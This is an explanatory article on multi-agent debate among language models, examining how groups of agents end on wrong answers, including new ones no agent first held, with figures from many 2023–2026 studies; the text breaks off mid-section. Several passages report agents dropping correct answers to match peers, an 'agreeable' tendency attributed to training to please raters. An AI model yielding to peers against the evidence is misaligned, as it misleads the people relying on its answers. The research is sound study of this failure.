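# When multi-agent AI debate converges on wrong answers that no agent held at the start

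## What multi-agent debate is and how a group can go wrong

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting one answer from several AI systems. A few large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Each participant, called an agent, is one running instance of a model, and the agents interact only by exchanging text. Researchers hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes, and they often do. But a group can also settle on a wrong answer even when one agent started with the right one, and it can settle on a wrong answer that no agent started with.

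Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer, some don't, and some let a judge decide. The evidence on groups that go wrong comes mostly from cooperative debate, in which all the agents work together to find the answer.

### Cooperative debate, step by step

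*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first versions of multi-agent debate. Each agent first writes out its reasoning and an answer without seeing the others' responses. These first answers make up round 0 (Du and colleagues start counting at 1). A program then pastes the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt, with an instruction to use them as additional information and answer again. This exchange can repeat for any number of rounds.

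Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds, all of them copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model now long outdated. They had no proof that the agents would ever agree, but the agents nearly always did. When the prompt encouraged agents to stick to their own solutions, debates ran longer and ended on better answers. Later designs tend to add an explicit rule for ending the debate. Motger and colleagues identified such a rule in 97 designs, of which 46.4% take a majority vote after the last round and 20.6% wait for all agents to agree, normally with a cap on the number of rounds.

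The natural comparison for debate is an ensemble, which asks several agents the same question and counts their answers without letting them talk. The usual rule is a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins even if fewer than half the agents gave it. Papers often call this a "majority vote". *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats the vote as a debate with zero rounds. Both procedures start from the same round 0 answers and can choose the final answer by the same rule, so any difference between their results comes from the debate rounds.

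Debate's advantage over a simple vote is less clear than early results suggested. Du and colleagues scored 69% with a vote and 82% with debate on a hundred arithmetic problems. On a hundred school maths problems, the scores were 81% and 85%, a gap within the margin of error. Choi and colleagues, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, found that voting did better on arithmetic, scoring 99% against at most 84% for debate. Across all seven of their tests, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best debate variant 73.8%. That gap comes entirely from arithmetic, since both methods average about 73% without it. With Llama3.1-8B, the vote stays about two points ahead even when arithmetic is excluded.

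Judged debate is a different procedure, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to oversee powerful AI. Two AI debaters argue for competing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides between them. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), for instance, assigns each side an answer to defend, so the judge's verdict determines the outcome and the debaters do not need to agree.

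### Three kinds of wrong ending

Suppose three agents debate a multiple-choice question with options A, B, C and D, and the right answer is A. If all three give the same wrong answer after some rounds, they have reached a wrong consensus. Consensus here means unanimity, but Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes that papers do not always make clear whether they mean unanimity or a majority. Working out what went wrong requires looking at the agents' round 0 answers.

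A group can reach a wrong answer in three ways. It may have kept a wrong majority answer, as when two agents said B at the start and the third joined them. A wrong minority answer may have won, as when a single agent said B and persuaded the other two. It seems simplest to count ties with these minority wins, since the winning answer had no lead at the start. Finally, the group may have ended on a wrong answer that no agent gave in round 0.

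That sorting only concerns where the winning answer came from. It leaves open whether the group lost a right answer, in the sense that at least one agent gave A in round 0 and the group finished somewhere else. People often run the two together, perhaps because the most striking cases combine them, but every combination can occur:

| Round 0 answers | All end on | Kind of ending | Did the group lose a right answer? | Plurality vote at round 0 |
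| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, B | B | keeps a wrong majority | yes | B, wrong |
| B, B, C | B | keeps a wrong majority | no | B, wrong |
| A, A, B | B | wrong minority wins | yes | A, right |
| B, C, C | B | wrong minority wins | no | C, wrong |
| A, A, B | D | new answer | yes | A, right |
| B, B, C | D | new answer | no | B, wrong |

The last column is relevant to choosing between debate and a vote. In the first row the group lost a right answer, but a vote would have lost it too. Only in the third and fifth rows did discussion turn a right decision into a wrong one. A vote at round 0 can't produce a new answer, so the last two endings can occur only in groups whose agents discuss, or at least reconsider, their answers.

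Any new answer is wrong if some agent already had the right one, but if no agent did, the group can only be right by reaching a new answer. Du and colleagues give an example of the second case, a problem about a 200 GB download that is interrupted for 20 minutes at 40% and then restarts from zero. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's wrong solution, ChatGPT changed its answer to 160, which is correct.

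They also print three failed debates on school maths problems, each between two agents and each failing in a different way. In one, the agents have to add up the socks and dishes of two people. Both leave out one of the items, answer 120 instead of 180, and agree with each other for the remaining rounds. Neither agent started with the right answer, and they never disagreed, so nothing prompted a correction.

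In another, a factory with five workers has an order for 400 toys and is 20 short after a ten-hour shift. Two workers make 6 toys an hour each, two make 4 each, and the question is how many the fifth makes. The group made 38 toys an hour and the four known workers account for 20, so the answer is 18. The agents began with 22 and 2. After one exchange, their answers were 7 and 18, so one agent was right. Then the agent with 7 set up the correct equation, 12 + 8 + x = 38, but solved it as 18/5, or 3.6. The other agent dropped its 18 and endorsed the same faulty working. By the definitions above, this counts as a new wrong answer but not as the loss of a right one, because neither agent had 18 in round 0. Comparing only the first and last rounds misses right answers that appear in between and are then dropped.

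In the remaining failure, the agents had to find the true size of a concert audience that someone had reported as 48, overstating it by 20%. One agent correctly answered 40 and the other calculated 38.4. The first agent switched to 38.4, and both then rounded to 38 because an audience can't include a fraction of a person. The group lost a right answer, but its final answer counts as new only if the grader treats 38 and 38.4 as different, as a program that compares strings of digits would.

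The question format also limits how many new answers can appear during a debate. If agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, they already hold both possible answers, so no new one can appear. If they give three different answers to a four-option question at round 0, only one new answer is possible. Questions with free numerical answers have no such limit. We can therefore infer little about the rate of new answers on one kind of test from the rate on another.

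Many studies don't record enough to make these distinctions. *MADIAVE* (2025), which applies debate to product attributes such as the shape of a pendant, sorts outcomes into correct convergence, incorrect convergence and no convergence. All six rows of the table would count as incorrect convergence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) more carefully sort each agent's change of answer into right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong. But these labels describe only individual agents. An agent that goes from right to wrong may have copied a peer or produced a new answer, and the group may still end up right.

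Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, do the bookkeeping for whole groups, measured against a round 0 vote. Their identity is

gain over the vote = H × R + N × I − V × L

where H is the share of questions on which some agent had the right answer but the vote missed it, and R is the fraction of those that the debate recovers. N is the share on which no agent had the right answer, and I the fraction of those on which the group finds it later. V is the share the vote gets right, and L the fraction of those that the debate spoils. To take invented numbers, suppose the vote is right on 70 questions out of 100, the right answer is present but outnumbered on 12, and absent on 18. If the debate recovers 5 of the 12, finds 2 of the 18 and spoils 4 of the 70, it gains three points over the vote.

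The identity shows that a debate can produce a net gain while still replacing some right answers with wrong ones. It doesn't separate the third row of the table from the fifth, because both count towards L whether or not any agent held the winning wrong answer in round 0.

### Why agreement counts for less once agents have talked

Du and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a student who solves an exam problem in two different ways. If both give the same answer, the student has good reason to trust it. This reasoning is sound, and agreement can be strong evidence. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over three wrong options. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and all three give the same wrong answer with a probability of only 0.7%, so when they agree, they are right about 97% of the time. If two of the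 agents instead copy the first, all three always agree but are right only 60% of the time.

A real debate lies between those two cases, and it doesn't start at the favourable end. Hao and colleagues point out that answers given without communication can still be statistically dependent. Copies of one model share the same training and tend to get the same questions wrong. Discussion then adds to any existing dependence.

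In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation ρ between agents' successes and failures in groups of three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). They converted it into a number of "effective independent voters", 3/(1 + 2ρ), which is three if the agents err independently and one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, the groups had between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9. In a reflection control, where the agents reconsidered just as often but never saw their peers' answers, they had between 1.70 and 2.10. Both ranges come from questions on which the agents disagreed at round 0. This excludes questions on which all three made the same mistake from the start, so the agents in the control probably look more independent than copies of a model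 generally are.

So after a long debate among these small models, three matching answers provide little more evidence than one. A reader can't tell this from the text of the debate. Du and colleagues saw agents confidently affirm wrong answers and cite the other agents' agreement as support. The problem also occurs when the agents are different models. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mixed groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, 23.9% of the questions in dispute at round 0 ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

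Quick agreement seems to be better evidence of a correct answer than slow agreement. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debates that finished after one round reached the correct answer about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. Harder questions presumably take longer to settle, so this doesn't show that the extra rounds lowered accuracy.

### What human groups have to do with it

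Psychologists and political theorists have long studied committees, juries and expert panels, where, much as in multi-agent debate, members form a view alone, hear the others, and produce a joint decision. They have named and run experiments on several ways this goes wrong, such as when groups discuss what everybody already knows and never pool what only one member knows. They have also tried remedies, like collecting estimates anonymously. Some of this work should apply to AI agents, because some of it is about information rather than human nature. If a member hears two others give the same answer and can't check their work, it can be reasonable to give way, whether the member is a person or an AI agent.

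The analogy with a human committee is weak in at least two places. First, committee members have different educations and blind spots, whereas 81.5% of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed run all agents on the same base model, so five agents may know hardly more than one. Second, people often give way for reasons unrelated to the question, such as wanting to be liked or not wanting to look foolish in front of a superior. A language model has no career and will not meet the other agents again after the run. Du and colleagues nonetheless found their agents rather "agreeable", and suspected that the cause was the training that teaches models to follow instructions and please human raters. If they are right, something like social pressure may affect the agents, but it comes from the training and the prompt, and remedies designed for human embarrassment may not reduce it.

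## How often groups of agents end on a new wrong answer

The most direct measure would be the share of wrong group answers that no agent gave in round 0. None of the counts in this section measures exactly that, but several put limits on it. On multiple-choice questions, groups seem to end on new answers very rarely. On maths problems with free numerical answers, groups of small models often do, though researchers have counted only the new answers that were right. Groups that lost a right answer one of their agents already had are much easier to find.

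### New answers among five copies of GPT-4o

Hao and colleagues wanted to know how many of the agents' answer changes were caused by their peers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, where most questions have ten options. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, eight of which have no second-round data. That leaves 1,040 disputed questions and, with five agents answering each, 5,200 agent-question pairs.

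Each agent then reconsidered each disputed question under three conditions, starting each time from its round 0 answer. In the reflection control, it saw only that answer. In the answers-only condition, it also saw which options its four peers had picked, and in the full-reasoning condition it saw their reasoning as well. The conditions ran separately, so nothing an agent wrote in one condition could influence the others.

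The agents changed 37.0% of their answers in the control, 46.9% when they saw peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the peers' reasoning. The last figure alone therefore greatly overstates the peers' influence. Of the 2,436 changes in the answers-only condition, 1,342 came from agents that had also changed in the control, though not always to the same answer. The wording of the instruction probably contributes to the changes. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt asked it to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

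That leaves 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer in the control. In 960 of them (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers alone. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong option to another. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer after seeing only the peers' answers but switched to one of them after reading the reasoning.

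In the answers-only condition, 295 of the 2,436 changes (12.1%) ended on an option that none of the five agents had picked in round 0. In the full-reasoning condition, only 38 of about 2,630 changes (1.4%) did. Hao and colleagues don't say how many of these new answers were right.

The published figures allow a rough guess at where the new answers came from. Among agents that kept their answer in the control, 1,094 changed it in the answers-only condition; 960 of those switched to a peer's answer, and the other 134 gave a new one. The remaining 161 new answers came from agents that had also changed their answer in the control. New answers came from 4.1% of the agents that kept their answer in the control and 8.4% of those that changed it, so many of them may reflect the model's own uncertainty about the question more than anything the peers contributed. Counting the new answers in the control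 would test this, but the published breakdown doesn't include that number.

Agents gave fewer new answers when they had more information from their peers. This is possibly because an agent that sees only a list of its peers' choices has to work the problem out again and may reach a new answer, while an agent with four worked solutions in its prompt can pick one of them.

### From individual changes to group answers

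These figures count individual agents, but they also put an upper limit on how often a whole group can have ended on a new answer. A group of five can agree on a new answer only if all five agents change to it. The full-reasoning condition had 38 changes to new answers, so this can have happened on at most seven of the 1,040 disputed questions (0.7%). A new answer can have won three of the five votes on at most twelve. In the answers-only condition, the limits are 59 questions for unanimity (5.7%) and 98 for three votes (9.4%). The true numbers are probably well below these limits, which assume that the new answers formed as many matching sets of five or three as possible. The limits also count new answers that were right.

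For comparison, Wang and colleagues' mixed groups reached a wrong consensus on about 24% of disputed questions (469 of 1,963). The comparison is loose because the models and procedures differ, but it suggests that agents who choose from a list and read one another's reasoning seldom all agree on a wrong option unless one of them has already picked it.

The option list explains part of this. An agent that makes an arithmetic slip can report the result only if it is on the list. But with ten options and five agents, at least five options are unchosen after round 0, so the agents could have switched to a new answer. They probably didn't because all five were copies of one model, and none had found those options convincing in round 0.

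An agent can also reach a right answer that none of its peers gave. In a separate test on 250 questions, Hao and colleagues chose which peer answers to show GPT-4o agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it in the control. When three peers gave one wrong answer and the fourth gave another, 5.6% of the agents found the right answer. When one peer gave the right answer and the other three agreed on a wrong one, 14.0% ended right. That share rose to 61.2% with two right peers and 89.2% with three.

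Agents that began with the right answer often abandoned it when no peer agreed with them. In 98 cases, an agent had the right answer, kept it in the control, and had no peer who agreed. The agent switched to a peer's wrong answer in 68.4% of these cases after seeing only the peers' answers, and in 95.9% after reading their full reasoning. Agents with three peers who agreed switched only about 6% of the time in either condition. Agents alone with a wrong answer also switched often. When a peer had the right answer, they adopted it in 60.1% of cases after seeing only answers and in 75.8% after reading the reasoning. When the researchers adjusted for the number of peers who agreed, agents were about eight or nine percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer than to abandon one.

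The agents' majority vote was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions, both after full reasoning and after the reflection control. Reading the peers' reasoning turned 107 group decisions from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. Even if two votes were enough to win, the 38 new answers could have decided at most 19 questions, so most of those 107 wrong decisions went to an option that some agent had picked at the start.

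These limits apply to one exchange, and further rounds would give agents more chances to produce new answers. The experiment also left out the 3,852 questions on which all five agents agreed in round 0. Agents that all start with the right answer could in principle abandon it during debate.

The results may not carry over to other models either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed with itself on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, and changed 11.9% of its answers on those in the control. Qwen3-Plus disagreed with itself on 337 and changed 74.1% in the control, but only 47.8% after seeing peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own. The counts of new answers cover only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the 1.4% is not a safe estimate for these two models, let alone for the frontier models of late 2026.

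### Free-response questions

New answers are much more common when agents can write any number. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies. The agents answered alone, then revised twice after reading their teammates' responses, and a plurality vote chose the team's answer.

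One run used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. On 595 of them, or 45%, both agents began wrong and the team ended right. Every one of these is a new answer at group level, and a good one. (Two agents can split their vote, in which case the program picks at random, so sometimes only one of the two may have ended right.)

The prompt explains a lot of this result, which makes it weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The prompt told the agents to give their final answer first and then a short rationale, so most of the models had to answer before doing any working. In the next round, they could read their own working and correct the answer.

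Fortuna and Bertalanič print one example, drawn at random from the 595, that shows how this happens. Carson's pipes freeze below 32 degrees, and each log he burns warms the house by 5 degrees. The day is 45 degrees and the night is 33 degrees colder, so the house would fall to 12 degrees and need 20 degrees of heating, or four logs. Both agents first answered 6. One gave that answer and then calculated 20 / 5 = 4 in its rationale. The other thought the house needed 12 degrees of heating and calculated 12 / 5 = 2.4 logs. After one exchange, both answered 4 and gave the first agent's reasoning.

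So no agent gave 4 as its first answer, although it already appeared in one agent's text. The first agent might well have corrected itself without a peer, while the second needed its teammate's argument. Counting only final answers doesn't distinguish these two cases.

Several other results suggest that much of the improvement came from the chance to think again:

- On GSM8K, revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 points with 29 peers.
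- A single agent with five times the token budget, and so more room to reason, gained 12.4 points on the same test.
- Two models, gpt-oss-20b and r1-distill-qwen-14b, reason before answering whatever the prompt says. In teams of five, they gained only 3.2 and 6.7 points on average across five tests, compared with 20.9 for phi4-14b.

Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute a substantial part of the gain to the answer-first format. They ran no reflection control, so the size of that part is unknown.

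Their results also allow a comparison of free-response and multiple-choice questions. If more groups end on the right answer than start with at least one right agent, the difference must come from groups that reached a right answer no agent held at the start. The table shows this comparison for teams of five, averaged over the 13 models.

| Test | Form of answer | At least one agent right in round 0 | Team right after two exchanges | Difference in points |
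| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | free | 43.3% | 61.9% | +18.6 |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | free | 23.2% | 32.9% | +9.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | free | 38.0% | 39.7% | +1.7 |
| MMLU-Hard (exam knowledge) | options | 61.5% | 55.2% | −6.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | options | 86.6% | 84.4% | −2.2 |

On GSM8K, teams reached a correct answer that no agent had at the start on at least 18.6% of the problems. The true figure is higher if they also lost some correct answers. The minimum on GSM-Hard is 9.7%, and the difference on MATH-500 is too small to mean much. On the two multiple-choice tests, however, teams finished with the correct answer less often than at least one agent started with it, so they must have lost a correct answer on at least 6.3% of the MMLU-Hard questions and 2.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions.

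These tests differ in subject as well as answer format. All three free-response tests are maths, where answering before working through the problem hurts most and a second look helps most. A fair comparison would give the same models the same questions with and without answer options.

Fortuna and Bertalanič provide more direct evidence that free-response questions produce a wider spread of answers. They ran thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which gave an average of 6.2 different answers to a GSM-Hard problem but only 1.1 to an MMLU-Hard question. Making the model's sampling more random raised these numbers to 13.0 and 1.3. Most of the extra answers were wrong, since the accuracy of a plurality vote hardly changed.

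Some groups probably end on a wrong number that no agent gave at first, since so many wrong numbers are possible. This happened in Du and colleagues' factory problem, where both agents ended on 3.6 toys an hour. But the 595 items include only teams that ended on the right answer, and there is no matching count of teams that ended on a new wrong one. Fortuna and Bertalanič plan to release every agent's answers from every round, which would be enough to produce that count.

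### When the group answer is an average

Counting new answers makes little sense for Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity that nobody is likely to know. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined the agents' estimates on these questions with a geometric mean, which averages their orders of magnitude, so the result is almost always a number that no agent gave. It is more useful to measure whether the discussion moves the group closer to the truth.

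One question was how long a line all the people in Australia would form if they joined hands. The reference answer is about 46 million metres. Four copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave estimates between 2.5 and 4 million, mostly because they reported about a tenth of the figure they had just calculated. The fifth estimated 25 million, by far the closest. After two exchanges, it had lowered its estimate to 4 million, although the agents had been told in the prompt that consensus was not the goal. It again multiplied 25 million people by 1.5 metres each, then divided by ten, explaining that most of its peers' estimates were around 4 million.

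The group clearly lost its best estimate here, but the answer of 4 million wasn't new, because another agent had already given it. Revision didn't make the Fermi estimates worse in general. At every team size, the share of team estimates within a factor of ten of the truth changed by less than one percentage point.

### How first majorities and right minorities fare

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* has the broadest figures on how debates end. The researchers ran groups of three, five or seven agents, using open-weight models from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Debates lasted up to five rounds, and a moderator chose the final answer if the agents still disagreed. The table shows outcomes as percentages of all debates on each test. The last two columns overlap with the others.

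| Test | Majority wrong, group ends right | Majority wrong, group ends wrong | Majority right, group ends wrong | Right minority succeeds | Right minority fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinQA (finance) | 12.8 | 50.3 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 16.3 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 24.9 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 13.2 | 32.5 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 56.2 | 36.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
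| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 16.3 | 62.7 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 3.3 | 26.3 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 28.8 |
| Overall | 20.7 | 40.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

Overall, about two thirds of wrong majorities led to a wrong final answer, while groups that began with a right majority lost it about one time in eleven. Right minorities failed more than twice as often as they succeeded, and they did worse in larger groups. With three agents, they succeeded in 7.9% of debates and failed in 11.4%. With seven agents, they succeeded in 2.5% and failed in 17.7%.

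Groups that started with a correct majority were far more likely to end wrong on the Ethics test than on any other. Correct minorities on that test failed to win over their group about fifteen times as often as they succeeded. Agents in this test choose between two labels. In a maths problem, an outnumbered agent can point to a step that its peers can check, but it may be harder to find anything as decisive in a moral judgement.

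The table also contains some indirect evidence of new right answers. Groups recovered from a wrong majority in 20.7% of debates, but a right minority was present in only 5.8%. In the other 15%, apparently no agent started with the right answer, so the group must have found it later. The same subtraction gives 15.0% for HotpotQA, 9.8% for MuSiQue, 6.7% for FinQA, 6.2% for MMLU and 1.4% for Ethics. The two tests with fixed options are lowest, as one would expect. Some of these new answers may have come more from evidence than from discussion, since many groups could use search or calculation tools.

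MedQA inflates the overall figure, and its numbers look implausible. They imply that at least one agent began with the right answer in at most 9.4% of debates, which is lower than a single agent would score by guessing among four or five options. Missing answers may partly explain this. About half of the MedQA debates have at least one response logged as "unknown" in some round, usually because the agent reasoned without choosing an option. If many of these came in round 0, some of the apparent recoveries may be cases where agents had not yet chosen an answer. This probably doesn't explain all of them, because an agent that gave no answer in one round usually gave none in the next.

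The table sorts debates only by whether the first majority and the final answer were right, so both columns for groups that had a first majority and ended wrong could include new wrong answers. In 40.6% of all debates, the first majority and the final answer were both wrong, so even a modest share of new answers there would be many debates.

The researchers also found that, across 3,211 failed debates, errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read their peers' answers. Mistakes in reasoning were more common before that point, and mistakes in reaching agreement became more common after it. This fits the idea that the first exchange causes many of the errors, but the peak is partly a matter of definition, because agents can't agree too early or ignore a correction until they have seen one another's answers. The later decline is partly due to debates that had already finished.

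### Logic puzzles and yes-or-no questions

Two further experiments found sharply different results for debate, but both results are possible even if groups rarely reach an answer that no agent held at the start. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which each player is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Three agents first assigned a role to every player, then discussed the players one at a time and revised their assignments. The standard team was gpt-5-nano, qwen-turbo and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. A vote on each player's role determined the group's solution.

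Debate raised the share of groups with a completely correct solution from 17.3% to 69.3% on four-player puzzles and from 3.3% to 36.0% on eight-player puzzles. The paper's other figures suggest that the groups were adopting correct solutions that one agent already had. On the four-player puzzles, the average agent was right 35.3% of the time in round 0, about twice as often as the vote. With three agents, this is possible only if, on at least 54% of the puzzles, exactly one agent had the full solution but was outvoted. If that agent, presumably the strongest of the three, then convinced the others, this would account for the whole four-player gain.

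At the end of the debate, the average agent was right on 77.1% of the four-player puzzles and the group on 69.3%. By the same arithmetic, on at least 23% of the puzzles one agent finished with a completely correct solution, but the others outvoted it and the group's answer was wrong.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often agents corrected themselves when they belonged to a wrong majority on a player's role. Gemini-2.5-flash did so 34.4% of the time and gpt-5-mini 30.0%, but gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so only 3.6% of the time in the standard team. All the models stayed right at least 97% of the time when they began in a right majority. Because the group votes on one player at a time, it can end up with a combination of roles that no agent proposed, even if individual agents rarely come up with new answers.

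Debate has made answers to yes-or-no questions worse. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) asked three models 1,189 questions about whether events that people had bet on had happened, and gave them all the same search results. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model that is named GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its results tables.

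A majority vote without discussion was right 82.9% of the time. After one exchange of answers and reasoning, the group was right 76.1% of the time, less often than any of the three models working alone. Of the 1,170 questions that both procedures covered, only the vote was right on 117 and only the debate was right on 37. On sports questions, accuracy fell from 92.9% with a confidence-weighted vote to 82.9% with debate, but on 50 questions about companies it rose from 58% to 68%.

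Kota attributes the losses to confident but mistaken models that persuaded others. That is plausible, but the experiment has no reflection control, and GPT-4o's behaviour on MMLU-Pro suggests that some of the answers would have changed anyway. Few of the 117 losses are likely to be new answers. With only two possible answers, a wrong answer can be new only if all three models began right, and at least two then had to change for the group to get it wrong. If one model began wrong, a single change by another was enough.

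## Why an agent gives up a right answer after reading its peers

Suppose an agent gives the right answer, A, and both of its peers say B. After reading their responses, the agent writes a paragraph of reasoning that ends with B. A reader of the transcript would assume that the paragraph shows why the agent changed its answer.

Batra and colleagues tested that assumption on the same small models they used to count effective voters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral and policy judgements, and safety decisions such as whether to refuse a harmful request. About 1,700 have a reference answer, which for safety questions is the behaviour the model should show. Each debate had a matching reflection control.

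### The answer is often fixed before the reasoning

The researchers took the responses in which an agent changed its answer, cut off the written reasoning at various points, and made the agent answer from there. At the earliest cut, the agent had read its prompt but written nothing. If the option it ranked highest at that point matched the answer it later gave, the change was fixed before the agent wrote any reasoning.

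In debate, this was true of 65.4% of changes for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. In the reflection control, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. Agents that kept their answer already favoured it at the earliest cut 97% to 99% of the time.

For roughly half of the changes in debate, the agent's written reasoning supports an answer that the model already favoured before writing it. The agent had read its peers' arguments in full by then, so they may still have influenced the answer. An agent in the control has no new arguments to read, so its changes must come from what it writes next or from chance.

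One control, run only on Qwen, is hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced the agent's reasoning with neutral filler, the gap between debate and reflection remained (62.9% against 15.6%). When they inserted reasoning about an unrelated question, the gap nearly disappeared (52.6% against 48.0%), and they conclude that this largely removes the effect. But the debate figure fell by only about 13 points, while the reflection figure more than doubled. Perhaps irrelevant reasoning makes an agent more likely to abandon its previous answer whether or not it has peers.

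### What in a peer's message changes the answer

Batra and colleagues also measured how a message changes the odds that the model gives to a peer's answer over its own previous one. For Qwen, peers' full responses multiplied those odds by about 7, compared with 1.8 for the final-answer lines alone and 3.7 for the reasoning without those lines. (The paper reports the logarithms of these factors.) Removing the final line doesn't fully separate the reasoning from the answer, because a worked solution usually reveals its answer earlier. Still, the result fits Hao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o agents with a right answer and no support gave it up more often when they saw their peers' reasoning as well as their answers.

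How the prompt describes the source of a response also matters. In a separate test, the researchers described a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They also swapped the labels on two responses, so the agent saw a peer's text labelled as its own earlier opinion. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that the agent chose the answer the change favoured.

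| Change to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer has a strong record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Peer is a professor instead of an ordinary person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Same text labelled as the agent's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A stated track record had more effect than a title in all three models. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to a source's record is sensible, but a standard debate prompt doesn't include the agents' records. Copies of one model have the same average record anyway, so it wouldn't help an agent work out which copy is right on a particular question.

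### How single changes add up to a wrong consensus

After three rounds, debate was more accurate than a round 0 vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points for Llama. Wrong consensus was also more common than in the reflection control for all three models: 9.8% of questions against 6.6% for Qwen, 19.2% against 11.8% for Llama, and 3.6 points more for Gemma. Accuracy and wrong consensus can rise together because a wrong two-to-one majority that becomes unanimous doesn't change the majority's accuracy, though it removes the dissent that might have warned a reader.

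Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 76% of the time for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. Among the groups that ended wrong, the figures were 76%, 80% and 84%. Batra and colleagues don't divide the other wrong endings into minority answers and new ones, so new answers account for at most 16% to 24% of all wrong endings in these groups, depending on the model. The share is probably much lower, because many of the questions have only two options, and a split group already holds both.

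Discussion also made groups more likely to settle on a wrong majority's answer. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimous on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, in the control.

The formula for the number of effective voters follows from the variance of an average. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one agent's score. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' scores, each pair has covariance ρv. The variance of the average of three scores is then

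(3v + 6ρv) / 9 = v(1 + 2ρ) / 3

If three agents' scores each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is v(1 + 2ρ)/3. For m independent agents with the same individual variance, it would be v/m. The average score of the three correlated agents is therefore as variable as that of m = 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent agents.

The reported 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds correspond to correlations of 0.97 to 0.90. If each agent is right 60% of the time, exactly one of two independent agents would be right on 48% of questions. At these correlations, that falls to between 1% and 5%. The reflection groups had 1.70 to 2.10 effective voters, corresponding to correlations of 0.38 to 0.21, so exactly one of two agents would be right on 30% to 38% of questions.

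On all questions with a reference answer, not just the disputed ones, the debating groups had 1.07 effective voters after three rounds, and the reflection groups had only 1.31 (Qwen), 1.62 (Llama) and 1.27 (Gemma). So copies of one model have little independence to lose. A low number of effective voters also doesn't mean the group is wrong.

### Whether the agent has changed its mind or only its statement

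A person who gives in to a committee may still privately disagree. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for something similar inside four open-weight models. They asked each model for facts that depend on an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer Madrid, the model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

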